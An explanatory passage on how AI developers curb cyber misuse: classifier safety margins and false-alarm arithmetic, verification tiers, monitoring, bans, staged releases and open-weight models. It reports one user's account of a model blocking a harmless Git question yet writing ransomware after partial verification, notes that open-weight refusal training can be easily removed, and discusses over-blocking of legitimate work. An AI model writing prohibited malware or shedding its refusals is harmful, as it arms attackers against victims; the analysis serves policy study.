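Anthropic calls this precautionary blocking a "safety margin". A wider margin stops more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The boundaries also seem to shift. In an early October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic told users that they could use its generally available models to look for flaws in their own source code, but that malware analysis might trigger a block. Malware analysis is close to work that Anthropic had listed as benign for Fable 5, so either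 the rule had changed or the margin was blocking work that Anthropic meant to allow.

These cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud or scams unless malware or something similar is involved, so even a perfect one would miss much ordinary cybercrime. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects.

### Why most alarms can be false

Anthropic describes what the classifiers are meant to do but gives no error rates. Those rates matter because even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged questions are legitimate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 security questions are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 90 malicious questions and 495 legitimate ones.

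| Invented case | Questions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, or about 15%. As with mistaken refusals, there are so many legitimate questions that even a small error rate makes most flags false.

If the company widens the safety margin, the classifier might catch 98% of malicious questions and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones. It would then stop eight more malicious questions and block 495 more legitimate ones, or about 62 for each extra malicious question it stops.

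A company can tolerate more errors when it blocks an answer than when it closes an account. Someone whose question is blocked can rephrase it or look up the answer, but banning everyone flagged in the first example would punish more than five people who asked innocent questions for every one who asked a malicious question. Human review helps because a reviewer can read the rest of the conversation.

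False alarms also affect some users more than others. A professional tester could see several in a morning, while someone who never asks about security may not see one in a year. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described in April 2026 asking Claude Code about patterns in the configuration options of Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to their code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request as a violation of its cyber content policy. The request sounds harmless, but a security researcher may well read configuration options to look for weaknesses, so the block could have been a precaution rather than a plain error.

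Helton applied for verification and a few days later got approval for dual-use work, but not for ransomware. He then asked Claude for ransomware, and it wrote it. In this one person's experience, the safeguards blocked a fairly innocent request but allowed one that Anthropic prohibits for everyone. His account concerns Claude Opus 4.7 and an earlier version of the verification scheme, so it is weak evidence of how either works now.

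### Checking who is asking

Identity checks give the company information that the conversation lacks. If approved professionals in the invented example asked 10,000 questions and only 10 were malicious, the same classifier would flag nine of the malicious questions and about 500 legitimate ones. Fewer than 2% of the questions it flagged would be malicious, which is a good reason to relax the classifier for people the company has checked.

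In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three levels. The table uses the 6 October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
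| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

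Some organisations may be denied access for reasons unrelated to their competence. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, even for approved users: denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference, physical damage, the mass destruction of data or devices, and any request with a stated malicious aim. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

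OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models often refused requests from many defenders. OpenAI introduced two tiers that month, arguing in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders had limited time to prepare for attacks by AI.

Daybreak Blue, the tier for defensive work, is open to organisations and to individuals aged 18 or over. Daybreak Red covers advanced authorised testing, and only approved businesses can apply. According to OpenAI, some safeguards can apply even with Red, and members may not test systems without authorisation or pass their access on to customers. After approval, members still have to switch on the reduced refusals.

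How much a member gains depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra refuses Blue users less only if their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra likewise keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. OpenAI's September results for Astra with Daybreak Blue therefore overstate what a defender with Blue alone can get under these rules.

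Both schemes disadvantage applicants without a track record. A student who wants to practise penetration testing cannot apply as an individual for the tier that covers it, and OpenAI's age limit excludes school pupils who enter hacking competitions. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, which may help its own students, but people teaching themselves do not have that option.

Even well-qualified people can be refused access. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher complained that OpenAI's system rejected their application even though the identity check had succeeded. The researcher said Anthropic had verified them immediately. This is one user's account, and the researcher suspected a bug.

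Identity checks also make approved accounts worth stealing. The man who breached 14 companies used a software developer's copy of Claude, and an account with fewer safeguards would have been more useful to him. This risk is probably part of why the companies have strict login rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI began requiring individual members to log in with a physical security device on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives existing members until 1 October to comply.

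Helton compares these schemes to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must identify account holders, learn what their normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely. The comparison works well for deterrence, since an offender who has shown a passport has more to lose. But a provider can't tell from a genuine passport what its owner will do next, and criminals hold bank accounts despite the rules.

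OpenAI says in *Daybreak for frontline defenders* that it has approved 2,000 organisations for its programme. This figure shows how many defenders have access but not how well the checks keep offenders out. A company cannot easily know that, because the offenders who matter most are those it wrongly approved.

### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring lets a company review weeks of stored activity and find patterns that no single request reveals, while classifiers scan a conversation as it happens. Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to let it keep their data for this purpose, and people review the automated flags by default.

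A company's rules set the grounds for a ban. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section, effective 15 September 2025, that lists prohibited attacks on computers and networks. Anthropic continued to allow people to look for flaws with the system owner's consent.

Bans have had mixed results. One North Korean group abandoned its other accounts after Anthropic banned two of them, while BabidiGhost's operation continued after his provider cut off his agent. A ban is much more disruptive to an offender who depends on one company's model than to one who can switch to another, who may be delayed by only a few hours.

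Banning a user does less to limit tutoring than to stop an AI agent carrying out an attack. Closing the account cuts off access to the agent, but a user who was being tutored keeps what they have learned. Tutoring is also harder to detect, and a company that banned people for asking months of questions about networks and programming would mostly ban students.

Offenders often use several companies' models, so a ban is more effective if other companies hear about it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish misuse reports that help others recognise the same methods, but the reports come out after the investigation, and offenders can read them too. Private warnings would be faster and could include details that identify an account. They would also spread mistakes, so a security tester whom one company wrongly banned might lose access everywhere.

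Companies' counts of banned accounts measure how much they enforce their rules. To learn how much crime the bans prevented, researchers would need to know how many banned users returned under another name, moved to another model or gave up. The companies can see only part of that.

### Keeping the strongest models back

A company can also delay a model's release or limit who gets it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI released it in September. In November, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, and at first offered it only to a few approved customers. Even an organisation with Daybreak Red needs separate approval to use it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the restriction to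 concern that the model could greatly increase cyberattacks if the wrong people got it.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope its users set, which is the company's own claim. Staying within scope keeps an agent from entering the wrong network by accident, but an offender may deliberately set a scope that includes a network they have no permission to enter.

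These restrictions tend to be temporary. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected companies. By October, individuals on an ordinary paid plan could use a newer Mythos if they passed the checks for Defense Access, though with more safeguards than a professional testing team would face. A six-month delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair flaws the model has found.

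Governments may also add limits. AsiaOne reports that China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The rules were still a draft, open for public comment.

### Models that anyone can download

None of the later measures works on an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. The developer cannot see the conversations, so it cannot screen or monitor them. It also has no accounts to close, and it cannot recall the files or add a safeguard it forgot. The released model keeps its refusal training, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who have the files can often reverse this training easily.

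In the same July 2026 analysis, AISI estimated how much time separates the open-weight models from the best closed ones. It tested both kinds on 70 short security tasks and had them attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It then looked for the closed model that each open one most resembled.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had shortened, since AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

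If the length of tasks that AI models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean that the best closed models could handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open models could.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it probably slightly understated their abilities. But two closed models from April 2026 had made unusually large advances, and AISI could not say whether open-weight developers would match them as quickly. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American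 models. In Moonshot's own test three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so a wide gap may not last.

Safeguards were also weak before anyone tampered with them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks.

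The cost of running a large model still protects against some novices. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can monitor and ban them if it chooses. Hosting can be cheap, though. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of the closed models, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

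The lag between the strongest models and open-weight ones protects least against teaching. A beginner who wants to know what an error message means does not need the best model, and an open-weight model from mid-2026 is far more capable than the GPT-4o tutor that Arizona's students used in 2025. Holding back the strongest models and checking who uses them can delay the spread of agents that break into networks by themselves, but a competent tutor is already available for download.
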